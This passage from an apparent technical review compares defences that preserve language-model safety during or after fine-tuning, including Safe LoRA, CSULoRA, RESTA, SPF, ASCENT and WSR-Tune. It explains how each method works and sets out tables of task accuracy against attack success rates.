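| Safe LoRA | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B 22%; Gemma-3-4B −8% |
| Safe LoRA | Ao and colleagues | Dialogue summaries | Llama-2 21%; Llama-3.2-1B 20%; Llama-3-8B −8%; Gemma-7B −12% |
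| Safe LoRA | Hsu and colleagues | Dialogue summaries | Llama-2 5%; Gemma 20% |
| Safe LoRA | Yi and colleagues | SST2, AG News, GSM8K | Starting accuracy missing; lost 0.8, 13.1 and 23.8 points |
| SaLoRA | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B 15%; Gemma-3-4B −7% |
| SaLoRA | Entesari and Fazlyab | GSM8K | Qwen-3.5-4B −5%; Qwen-3.5-9B 84%†; Llama-3.1-8B 12% |
| GuardSpace | Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K | Llama-2 −42%; Qwen-2 6% |
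| SPLoRA | Ao and colleagues | Dialogue summaries | Llama-2 2%; Llama-3.2-1B −2%; Llama-3-8B −28%; Gemma-7B −19% |
| SPLoRA | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B 19%; Gemma-3-4B −30% |
| Antidote | Huang and colleagues | GSM8K | Llama-2 about 33% (approximate start) |
| Antidote | Huang and colleagues | SST2 | Llama-2 about 3% to 4% (approximate start) |
| Antidote | Huang and colleagues | AG News | Starting accuracy missing; lost 4.7 points |
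| NLSR | Yi and colleagues | SST2, AG News, GSM8K | Starting accuracy missing; gained 0.4, lost 1.0 and gained 4.6 points |
| SafeMERGE | Djuhera and colleagues | GSM8K | Llama-2 9%†; Llama-3.1 −6%†; Qwen-2 −24%; Qwen-2.5 −6% |
| SafeMERGE | Djuhera and colleagues | PubMedQA | Llama-2 2%; Llama-3.1 −5%†; Qwen-2 −12%; Qwen-2.5 −13% |
| CSULoRA | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B 40%; Gemma-3-4B −17% |

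Antidote's accuracies before fine-tuning are estimates. For GSM8K, the estimate is the accuracy of the model trained at a tiny learning rate. For SST2, it could be 26.72%, which Lisa, a defence that holds the model close to its aligned weights, scored after 100 training examples, or the 50% expected from guessing. With either SST2 estimate, pruning removed only 3% to 4% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

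The share of the fine-tuning gain that Safe LoRA loses ranges from −53% to 108%, so no single figure describes it well. Tuning explains part of the range. When Hsu and colleagues, Djuhera and colleagues and Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned the cut-off or picked the most accurate checkpoint, Safe LoRA lost at most 27% of the gain and often none. All the losses above 50% come from a cut-off fixed in advance or from a checkpoint chosen only for safety. A negative share means that task performance rose after the edit, but this may be because the fine-tuning had overfitted or gone badly in some other way.

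### Which tasks lose the most?

Tasks that require several steps of reasoning seem to lose more performance than tasks with a one-word answer. For Vishnubhotla and colleagues' two Llama models combined, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoints lost 22% of the gain on Science10k and 8% on GSM8K, but only 2% on ARC and 1% on BoolQ. Antidote also lost far more on GSM8K than on SST2, as did Safe LoRA in Yi and colleagues' tests.

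A likely reason is that much of the gain on a one-word task comes from learning the answer format. Llama-1B scored 19.28% on ARC before fine-tuning, below the 25% or so expected from guessing, and 68.64% after it. Keeping a small part of the update may be enough to preserve the format. A worked solution is more fragile because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

The evidence for this ranking is reasonably consistent on Llama models but weak elsewhere. Safe LoRA raised GSM8K accuracy on four Qwen models across two studies, but it eliminated the gain on a fifth in tests by Entesari and Fazlyab. In the same tests, Llama-3.1-8B also lost more than half of its gain on each of two classification tasks, SST-2 and AG News. The comparison doesn't cover demanding work such as programming, where a company might have the most to lose. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their models to complete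 code but did not test that skill after projection.

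## Do softer corrections keep more of the task?

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues propose CSULoRA ("closest safe update low-rank adaptation") as a soft alternative to hard methods. Like Safe LoRA, it edits a finished adapter and takes its safe directions from V, but it shrinks whatever lies outside those directions instead of deleting it.

### How CSULoRA divides an update

Safe LoRA projects only on the output side of a weight matrix. CSULoRA projects on both sides, an idea from OPLoRA, an earlier method that keeps adapters from overwriting a model's general knowledge. For each matrix with an adapter, CSULoRA finds enough of V's strongest output directions to hold 95% of V's energy and makes them the columns of a matrix U_L. It does the same with V's input directions to get U_R. The two projectors are

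P_L = U_L U_Lᵀ and P_R = U_R U_Rᵀ.

Multiplying ΔW by P_L on the left keeps only changes to safe outputs, and multiplying by P_R on the right keeps only changes that respond to safe inputs. Together they split the update into four blocks:

- P_L ΔW P_R: safe inputs, safe outputs
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R): other inputs, safe outputs
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R: safe inputs, other outputs
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R): other inputs, other outputs

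Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and only the first of each is safe. The four blocks are then the four entries. An update with rows (2, 1.73) and (1, 1.41) has block energies of about 4, 3, 1 and 2. Because the blocks are perpendicular, their energies add up to the total energy of about 10.

### The closest safe update

CSULoRA looks for a new update X that stays near the original but has less energy in the three blocks that are not fully safe. It minimises

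½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b ‖X_b‖²,

where the sum runs over those three blocks and λ_b is the penalty on block b. Since the blocks are perpendicular, each can be solved separately. For an entry w in a block with penalty λ, the quantity to minimise is ½(x − w)² + ½λx². Setting its derivative to zero gives x − w + λx = 0, so

x = γw, with γ = 1/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 0 leaves the entry unchanged, a penalty of 1 halves it, and no finite penalty reduces it to zero. The fully safe block has no penalty, so it stays the same.

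The user does not choose the penalties. CSULoRA computes each one from the block's energy E_b:

λ_b = E_b / (E_safe + 0.05 × E_total).

Here E_safe is the energy of the fully safe block. The constant 0.05 (β in the paper) keeps the divisor from getting close to zero when that block has almost no energy. The table shows the calculation for the example above and for a second update with most of its energy outside both subspaces.

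| Block | Energy | λ | γ | Energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe inputs and outputs | 4 | none | 1 | 4.00 |
| Safe outputs only | 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Safe inputs only | 1 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| **First update** | **10** | | | **6.71** |
| Safe inputs and outputs | 0.5 | none | 1 | 0.50 |
| Safe outputs only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safe inputs only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
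| Neither | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Second update** | **10** | | | **1.10** |

CSULoRA's soft rule keeps more of both updates than a hard two-sided projection, which would keep only the fully safe block (4 units of the first update and 0.5 of the second). However, Safe LoRA does not project on both sides. A true projection on the output side alone would keep the first two blocks, which is 7 units of the first update and 1.5 of the second, slightly more than the soft rule in both cases. A soft two-sided correction can therefore remove more of an update than a hard one-sided projection.

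### When the soft rule becomes nearly hard

In the second update, CSULoRA cut the largest block to 12% of its size and about 1% of its energy, effectively deleting it. The constant β limits how far a block can shrink. If a whole update lay in one unsafe block, λ would be 1/0.05 = 20, and the block would keep 1/21 of its size and 0.2% of its energy.

How often this happens depends on how many directions it takes to cover 95% of V's energy, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do not report. For an update with no particular relation to V, the formulas imply that the share CSULoRA keeps could vary widely between models. If the safe subspaces contain half of all directions on each side, the four blocks have equal energy and CSULoRA keeps 47% of the total. If they contain a tenth of the directions, it keeps 4%.

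The 95% rule is itself a hard threshold on V's directions. The penalties also depend only on a block's size, not on how far it is from the safe directions. In the first update, the block outside both subspaces keeps 69% of its size, while the block with safe outputs keeps only 60% because it is larger.

Doubling the whole update doubles every entry of the corrected update, so the proportions between entries stay the same. SPLoRA's distance score lacks this advantage.

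### Returning to low rank

Scaling the update's four blocks by four different factors can double its rank, so a rank-16 adapter may need rank 32 to hold the corrected update. CSULoRA therefore splits the corrected matrix into perpendicular components and keeps only the r strongest, where r is the original adapter's rank. Their sum is the closest rank-r matrix to the corrected one, and its two thin factors replace B and A.

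For example, an update with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) has rank 1. CSULoRA's shrinkage changes the rows to about (2, 1.06) and (0.82, 0.82), which raises the rank to 2. Returning to rank 1 discards about 1.4% of the remaining energy. The loss is small here, but Marchenko Breneur and colleagues give only a formula for it and no measured values. Returning to low rank is a hard deletion that also slightly changes the fully safe block, so their statement that CSULoRA preserves that block exactly holds only before this step.

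### The comparison on two models

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 20,000 examples. Of these, 19,000 taught the model to follow instructions with several constraints, and 1,000 were harmful requests with unsafe answers. They measured task performance by averaging IFEval's four accuracy scores, and safety by the attack success rate on AdvBench. Each cell gives the IFEval average, then the attack success rate.

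| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.57% / 2.69% | 76.50% / 2.50% |
| LoRA, no defence | 82.96% / 60.58% | 84.42% / 48.85% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89% / 62.12% | 85.06% / 4.04% |
| SPLoRA | 81.21% / 52.31% | 86.77% / 50.19% |
| SaLoRA | 81.59% / 40.58% | 85.00% / 54.62% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 81.77% / 71.54% | 84.39% / 49.23% |
| RESTA | 66.47% / 5.19% | 63.57% / 6.54% |
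| CSULoRA | 79.20% / 1.73% | 85.78% / 1.35% |

AlignGuard-LoRA adds penalties to the training objective, and RESTA adds a safety vector to the finished model. CSULoRA was the safest method on both models. With Llama, it scored 73.29% on the ARC-Challenge science questions, almost the same as plain LoRA's 73.38%, so it does not seem to have damaged general ability.

The results do not support the claim that hard methods reduce task performance more than softer ones. On Llama, CSULoRA lost 3.76 points, or 40% of the gain from fine-tuning, while Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and SaLoRA lost 15% to 22%. However, these three did not restore safety. On Gemma, none of the three reduced task performance, and SPLoRA had the highest task score of any method.

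The ranking on Llama is uncertain, because IFEval has only 541 prompts and CSULoRA trails the three hard methods by 1.7 to 2.4 points, not much more than the standard error of a single score. But CSULoRA should have been clearly ahead if softer corrections keep more of the task, and it was not.

A better test would compare methods at the same level of safety. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA nearly allow this on Gemma, where both almost restored the original attack success rate. Their IFEval scores there differ by 0.72 points, too little to show which is better. On Llama, the test would require raising Safe LoRA's cut-off until its attack success rate fell to about 2%, then measuring task performance. Safe LoRA might well lose more performance than CSULoRA, but nobody has published that result.

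Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran every competing method at its default or recommended settings. Safe LoRA used a cut-off of 0.5, and SPLoRA pruned ten layers. If those ten are individual weight matrices, they make up less than a tenth of the 112 that had adapters in Llama, which would explain why SPLoRA changed so little. Using defaults is a fair test of what a user gets without tuning, but a poor test of whether hard edits must reduce task performance, since a method that barely edits the model will preserve both its task performance and its harmful behavior.

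The paper ranks methods by multiplying the IFEval average by the share of harmful requests refused. CSULoRA comes first, with 77.83 on Llama and 84.62 on Gemma. The measure fully counts skill the model had before fine-tuning, so on Llama the original model scores 71.59, higher than every method except CSULoRA. RESTA comes next with 63.02, even though it made the model worse at the task than it was at the start.

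Each result also comes from a single training run. The researchers counted refusals by searching answers for set phrases, including statements that a request is illegal or harmful, so an answer that gives such a warning and then complies can count as safe. They acknowledge that this method cannot judge whether an answer is harmful. Detection errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 60% and 2%, but CSULoRA beat the original model by only five requests out of 520 on Llama and six on Gemma, too few to show that it made either model safer.

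They also leave out the simple control of multiplying the whole update by a constant such as 0.5, which needs neither V nor a base model. If this restored refusals and kept 60% of the gain on Llama, the four blocks would be adding nothing.

CSULoRA's two fixed constants also matter. Setting β to 0.5 instead of 0.05 would have kept 3.3 units of the second update above instead of 1.1. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do not show how the results change with either constant. CSULoRA's constants worked on both of their models, while Safe LoRA's fixed default of 0.5 worked on only one, but two models is a small sample.

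### Adding a safety vector back

A developer can add safety to the model instead of removing harm from the update. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduces RESTA, which treats a fine-tuning update as a useful change plus a step backwards along a safety vector. Suppose the useful change is (4, 3) and fine-tuning also moves the model by (0, −5), for a total update of (4, −2). Adding the safety vector (0, 5) restores (4, 3) exactly, which an orthogonal projection could not do.

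A developer gets the vector by subtracting an unsafe model's weights from a safe model's. *LSSF* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on a small amount of toxic data is enough to make the unsafe version. The difference contains more than safety, though. If the vector were (−2, 5), adding it would give (2, 3) and halve the horizontal part of the skill. *LSSF* calls a part like the −2 a "general suppression component" that impairs ordinary tasks, and its method adds back only the few strongest directions of the vector.

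This may be why RESTA did so badly at the task in the CSULoRA comparison. It lost 176% of the gain from fine-tuning on Llama and 263% on Gemma, so both models scored well below where they were before fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues saw a similarly large drop on mathematics. The CSULoRA tests fixed the scale of the added vector at 0.5, and a smaller value might have preserved more task performance but made the models somewhat less safe.

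*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* retests several defences after full fine-tuning on mathematics problems and reports milder results. The first four models below are Llama chat or instruct models. Each cell gives accuracy, then the attack success rate averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). The last column shows the paper's own method.

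| Model | No defence | RESTA | Safe Delta | AsFT | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.2% / 20.8% | 36.9% / 10.6% | 19.8% / 5.6% | 19.7% / 5.3% | 39.0% / 6.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 45.9% / 10.0% | 44.2% / 10.3% | 28.4% / 1.0% | 28.4% / 0.9% | 49.6% / 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.5% / 8.7% | 20.6% / 8.1% | 6.5% / 6.5% | 7.8% / 7.1% | 22.4% / 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1% / 9.3% | 10.6% / 6.7% | 1.2% / 4.6% | 5.7% / 3.4% | 13.7% / 5.6% |
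| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.3% / 3.6% | 66.9% / 1.8% | 66.9% / 3.8% | 71.6% / 3.7% | 70.8% / 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.8% / 5.4% | 57.9% / 4.6% | 64.4% / 4.5% | 36.6% / 4.8% | 70.8% / 5.0% |

RESTA halved the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B while lowering accuracy by about four points, but on Llama-2-13B it lowered accuracy without making the model safer. On Gemma it lowered accuracy by 12 points and improved safety by less than one point.

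### Removing changes, then repairing the model

*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It estimates how much each part of the update harms safety, then selects the changes that preserve the most usefulness while keeping the total safety loss under a limit. Finally, it adds a compensation vector to offset the remaining safety loss. The selection is hard, in that each change is either kept or dropped entirely, but the method does not have to drop every harmful change because the vector compensates for those it keeps.

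Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta keeps models safe on four varied datasets without affecting the performance gain from benign data. In the retest above, however, fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics data brought Llama-2-7B's task score to 41.2%, and Safe Delta cut it to 19.8%.

The paper's main results omit the models' accuracy before fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate how much of the gain was lost. Other studies report accuracy of about 14% to 23% for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same problems, which suggests that most of the gain disappeared. On Llama-2-13B, Safe Delta and AsFT ended with identical accuracy, 28.43%, although they work in different ways. Most likely, both left the model almost as it was before fine-tuning.

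The retest comes from a rival, and Safe Delta has a limit on safety loss that the user must set. A strict limit would produce this result. The disagreement therefore shows how much the results depend on that limit, and a company would need to test both safety and task performance to find a good one.

### Penalising unsafe directions during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use one of the additional training objectives that CSULoRA's abstract counts as hard interventions. Theirs adds a penalty to the task loss:

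task loss + λ‖(I − P)ΔW‖²,

where P is the exact projector that Safe LoRA builds from V. The model may still learn outside the supposedly safe directions, but it pays for doing so, and it can look for another way to learn the same skill. With λ = 0 this is plain fine-tuning, and a very large λ amounts to a hard projection. AsFT also inherits the exact projector's flaw, so the penalty is always zero if V is square and invertible.

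Yang and colleagues justify the penalty with measurements on Llama-2-7B. Harmful updates had a cosine of about 0.0006 with V, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, from which they infer that harm lies mostly perpendicular to alignment. This is weak support, because nearly every update, including the useful ones, is almost perpendicular to any single direction in a space with so many dimensions. Their random figure is also oddly high, since two unrelated directions in one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. The published comparison doesn't give the cosine for benign updates, which is needed to show that the penalty targets harm.

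The AsFT experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 0% to 20% were harmful. On average, the model without a defence gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of harmful requests and had a task accuracy of 83.3%. Safe LoRA reduced unsafe answers to 6.8% but lowered accuracy to 81.0%, while AsFT reduced unsafe answers to 4.1% with an accuracy of 83.8%. When the data contained nothing harmful, Safe LoRA's scores were identical to those without a defence, so its threshold probably selected no layers.

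A gradual penalty can evidently reduce task accuracy as much as a hard deletion. In the retest, AsFT's accuracy fell by about half on Llama-2-7B and Gemma but rose on Qwen. Yang and colleagues had used rank-8 adapters for their main tests, while the retest used full fine-tuning, where the same penalty may act much more strongly.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* gives direct evidence that such objectives need tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on four tasks, the best balance between a safety term and a task term varied by task, and some of the acceptable ranges barely overlapped. Four defences that mix safety data into training also weakened as training went on. With these defences, the attack success rate on that model ranged from 5% to 25% after five passes through purely harmful data, and from 26% to 65% after 20 passes.

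### Projecting only when safety and the task conflict

The same paper proposes safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which is a hard projection but loses almost none of the task. It acts on the gradient at every training step:

1. Compute the task gradient from a batch of the user's data.
2. Compute a safety gradient from a single example, a request to get around safety checks paired with a refusal.
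3. Take the inner product of the two. If it is zero or positive, the step does not work against safety, so apply the task gradient unchanged.
4. If it is negative, find the strongest directions of the safety gradient, about ten per matrix, and remove them from the task gradient.

This removes so little because most of the safety gradient's energy lies in a few directions. In the paper's measurements of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten directions held 85% of that energy, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. If the task gradient has no special relation to those ten directions, deleting them from 4,096 removes about 0.24% of the task gradient's energy. The paper's convergence theorem gives a similar figure, in which training slows by a factor of 4,096/4,086, or about 0.24%.

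The results suggest that the real loss is no larger than that calculation predicts. It could have been larger, because the calculation assumes the two gradients are unrelated, whereas SPF projects when they conflict. Each cell gives the value before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning, and with SPF.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success, mathematics data | Attack success, harmful data |
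|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% → 84.9% → 84.7% | 1.5% → 7.6% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 95.5% → 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% → 51.5% → 51.5% | 23.6% → 29.4% → 1.8% | 23.6% → 98.5% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% → 80.9% → 80.9% | 12.1% → 14.5% → 0.3% | 12.1% → 98.8% → 12.4% |

SPF lost about 2% of the gain on Llama and nothing on the other two models. When the task was turning questions into database code, it lost less than 1% of the gain on each of the three.

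Mistral was much safer after mathematics training than before. Avoiding damage alone cannot explain this improvement. SPF may keep the training steps that happen to improve safety and block the ones that harm it.

These findings need not conflict with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, who failed to find separate safety directions. They looked at whole updates, which add up thousands of steps, while SPF re-estimates the safety directions at every step. Re-estimating them also answers part of Springer and colleagues' objection to fixed subspaces.

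### ASCENT's one-sided shrinkage

Even SPF deletes the safety-related part of a step in both directions once it detects a conflict. *ASCENT* describes a finer rule. It first estimates how each weight affects safety, by having the model answer 50 harmful prompts and tracing a judge model's safety rating back to the weights. It then breaks this safety gradient into components and keeps the 32 strongest in each matrix. If c is the amount of the task update along one of them, the new amount is

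c if c ≥ 0, and c/(1 + λw²) if c < 0,

where w is the component's relative strength. This is CSULoRA's shrinkage formula with a different penalty, and it leaves alone any change that makes the model safer.

The shrinkage is very mild at the published setting of λ = 1. The squares of the 32 strengths add to 1, so if the strengths were all equal, each harmful component would keep 1/(1 + 1/32), or about 97%, of its size. Even if one component held all the strength, it would keep half its size. Most of ASCENT's safety presumably comes from its other part, which moves the weights a small distance every 16 training steps in the direction that should improve safety most.

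The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on benign data. Each cell gives the task score, then the attack success rate.

| Task | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 28.0 / 24.0% | 45.0 / 34.5% | 43.7 / 28.0% | 45.8 / 9.0% |
| AG News | 78.6% / 24.0% | 94.0% / 39.0% | 94.2% / 33.5% | 95.0% / 2.5% |
| GSM8K | 82.4% / 24.0% | 86.0% / 29.0% | 83.4% / 26.5% | 86.6% / 9.5% |
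| OpenBookQA | 77.6% / 24.0% | 86.0% / 31.5% | 83.4% / 28.0% | 87.6% / 5.5% |

Safe LoRA again kept most of the fine-tuning gain on two tasks and left much of the safety damage unrepaired. It lost 31% of the gain on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 72% on GSM8K, where fine-tuning had added only 3.6 points.

ASCENT uses repeated safety feedback that Safe LoRA does not, so the paper includes matched controls. One control added safety on the same schedule but did not change the task update. Across two models and four tasks, this control lowered the attack success rate by 13.6 points and the task score by 6.6 points compared with plain fine-tuning. Full ASCENT lowered the attack success rate by 24.4 points and raised the task score by 0.9 points.

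If this is right, the shrinkage recovered seven or more points of task performance. It is hard to see how a formula that alters 32 components per matrix, most of them probably by a few percent, could have such a large effect. The paper does not explain this, and an independent test would be valuable.

The training was also light, with 80 steps at a low learning rate and no harmful examples. ASCENT used the same settings for all four models in the paper, which counts in its favour. Extending the interval between safety steps from 16 to 24 training steps raised the attack success rate by about four points and hardly changed the task scores.

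### Changing coordinates before freezing weights

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* attributes the failure of earlier methods to the coordinates they use. Suppose refusals depend on the sum of two weights, a + b, and both start at 1. Freezing a does not protect the refusals, because training can still lower b. But the weights can also be written as their sum and their difference. If the sum is frozen, training may still move the weights to 1.5 and 0.5, but the refusals survive because the sum is still 2.

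The method, WSR-Tune, finds such coordinates from data. It runs harmful prompts with safe refusals through the model, collects the inputs to each layer, and finds the perpendicular directions along which these inputs have the most energy. It uses these directions as the new input coordinates and scores every coefficient in them by how strongly it affects the loss on the safety examples. It then freezes the top 10% and trains the rest. This is a hard mask, so if it preserves task performance, a hard threshold does not in itself harm the task.

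In the six-model table above, WSR-Tune scored 2.2 points lower than undefended fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B and higher on the other five models. It reduced the attack success rate on all six, though only slightly on Qwen and Gemma, which had little damage to repair. On Llama-2-7B, freezing the most important weights in the new coordinates rather than the original ones lowered the attack success rate from 9.2% to 6.9%, but also lowered accuracy from 40.4% to 39.0%.

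The share of frozen coefficients hardly matters. With 1% frozen, the attack success rate was 6.8% and accuracy was 38.8%, almost the same as with 10%, so a user would have little to tune. But the benefit may then come mainly from the change of coordinates rather than the freezing, because common training algorithms scale each coordinate's steps separately and so behave differently after a rotation. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would show whether it does, but the paper's main ablation does not include this test.

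### What each method needs in exchange

| Method | Edit | Stage | Data and other models | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSULoRA | Soft shrinkage | After training | Base model | β and the 95% cut-off, both fixed |
| RESTA | Added safety vector | After training | Unsafe version of the model | Scale of the vector |
| Safe Delta | Hard selection, then added safety | After training | A way to estimate safety loss | Limit on safety loss |
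| AsFT | Soft penalty | During training | Base model | Weight of the penalty |
| SPF | Hard projection, only on conflict | During training | One safety example | Number of directions, about 10 |
| ASCENT | Soft shrinkage and added safety | During training | 50 harmful prompts per estimate, judge model | Rank, step size, penalty, interval |
| WSR-Tune | Hard freeze in new coordinates | During training | Safety examples | Share frozen |

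The three methods with the smallest measured losses, SPF, ASCENT and WSR-Tune, all use safety examples or harmful prompts and act during training, and two of the three rely on hard edits. A company that runs its own fine-tuning service can easily meet those conditions, but someone who has downloaded a finished adapter can use only the first three methods listed in the table. Of those, CSULoRA is the easiest to apply, as long as the developer has released the base model.
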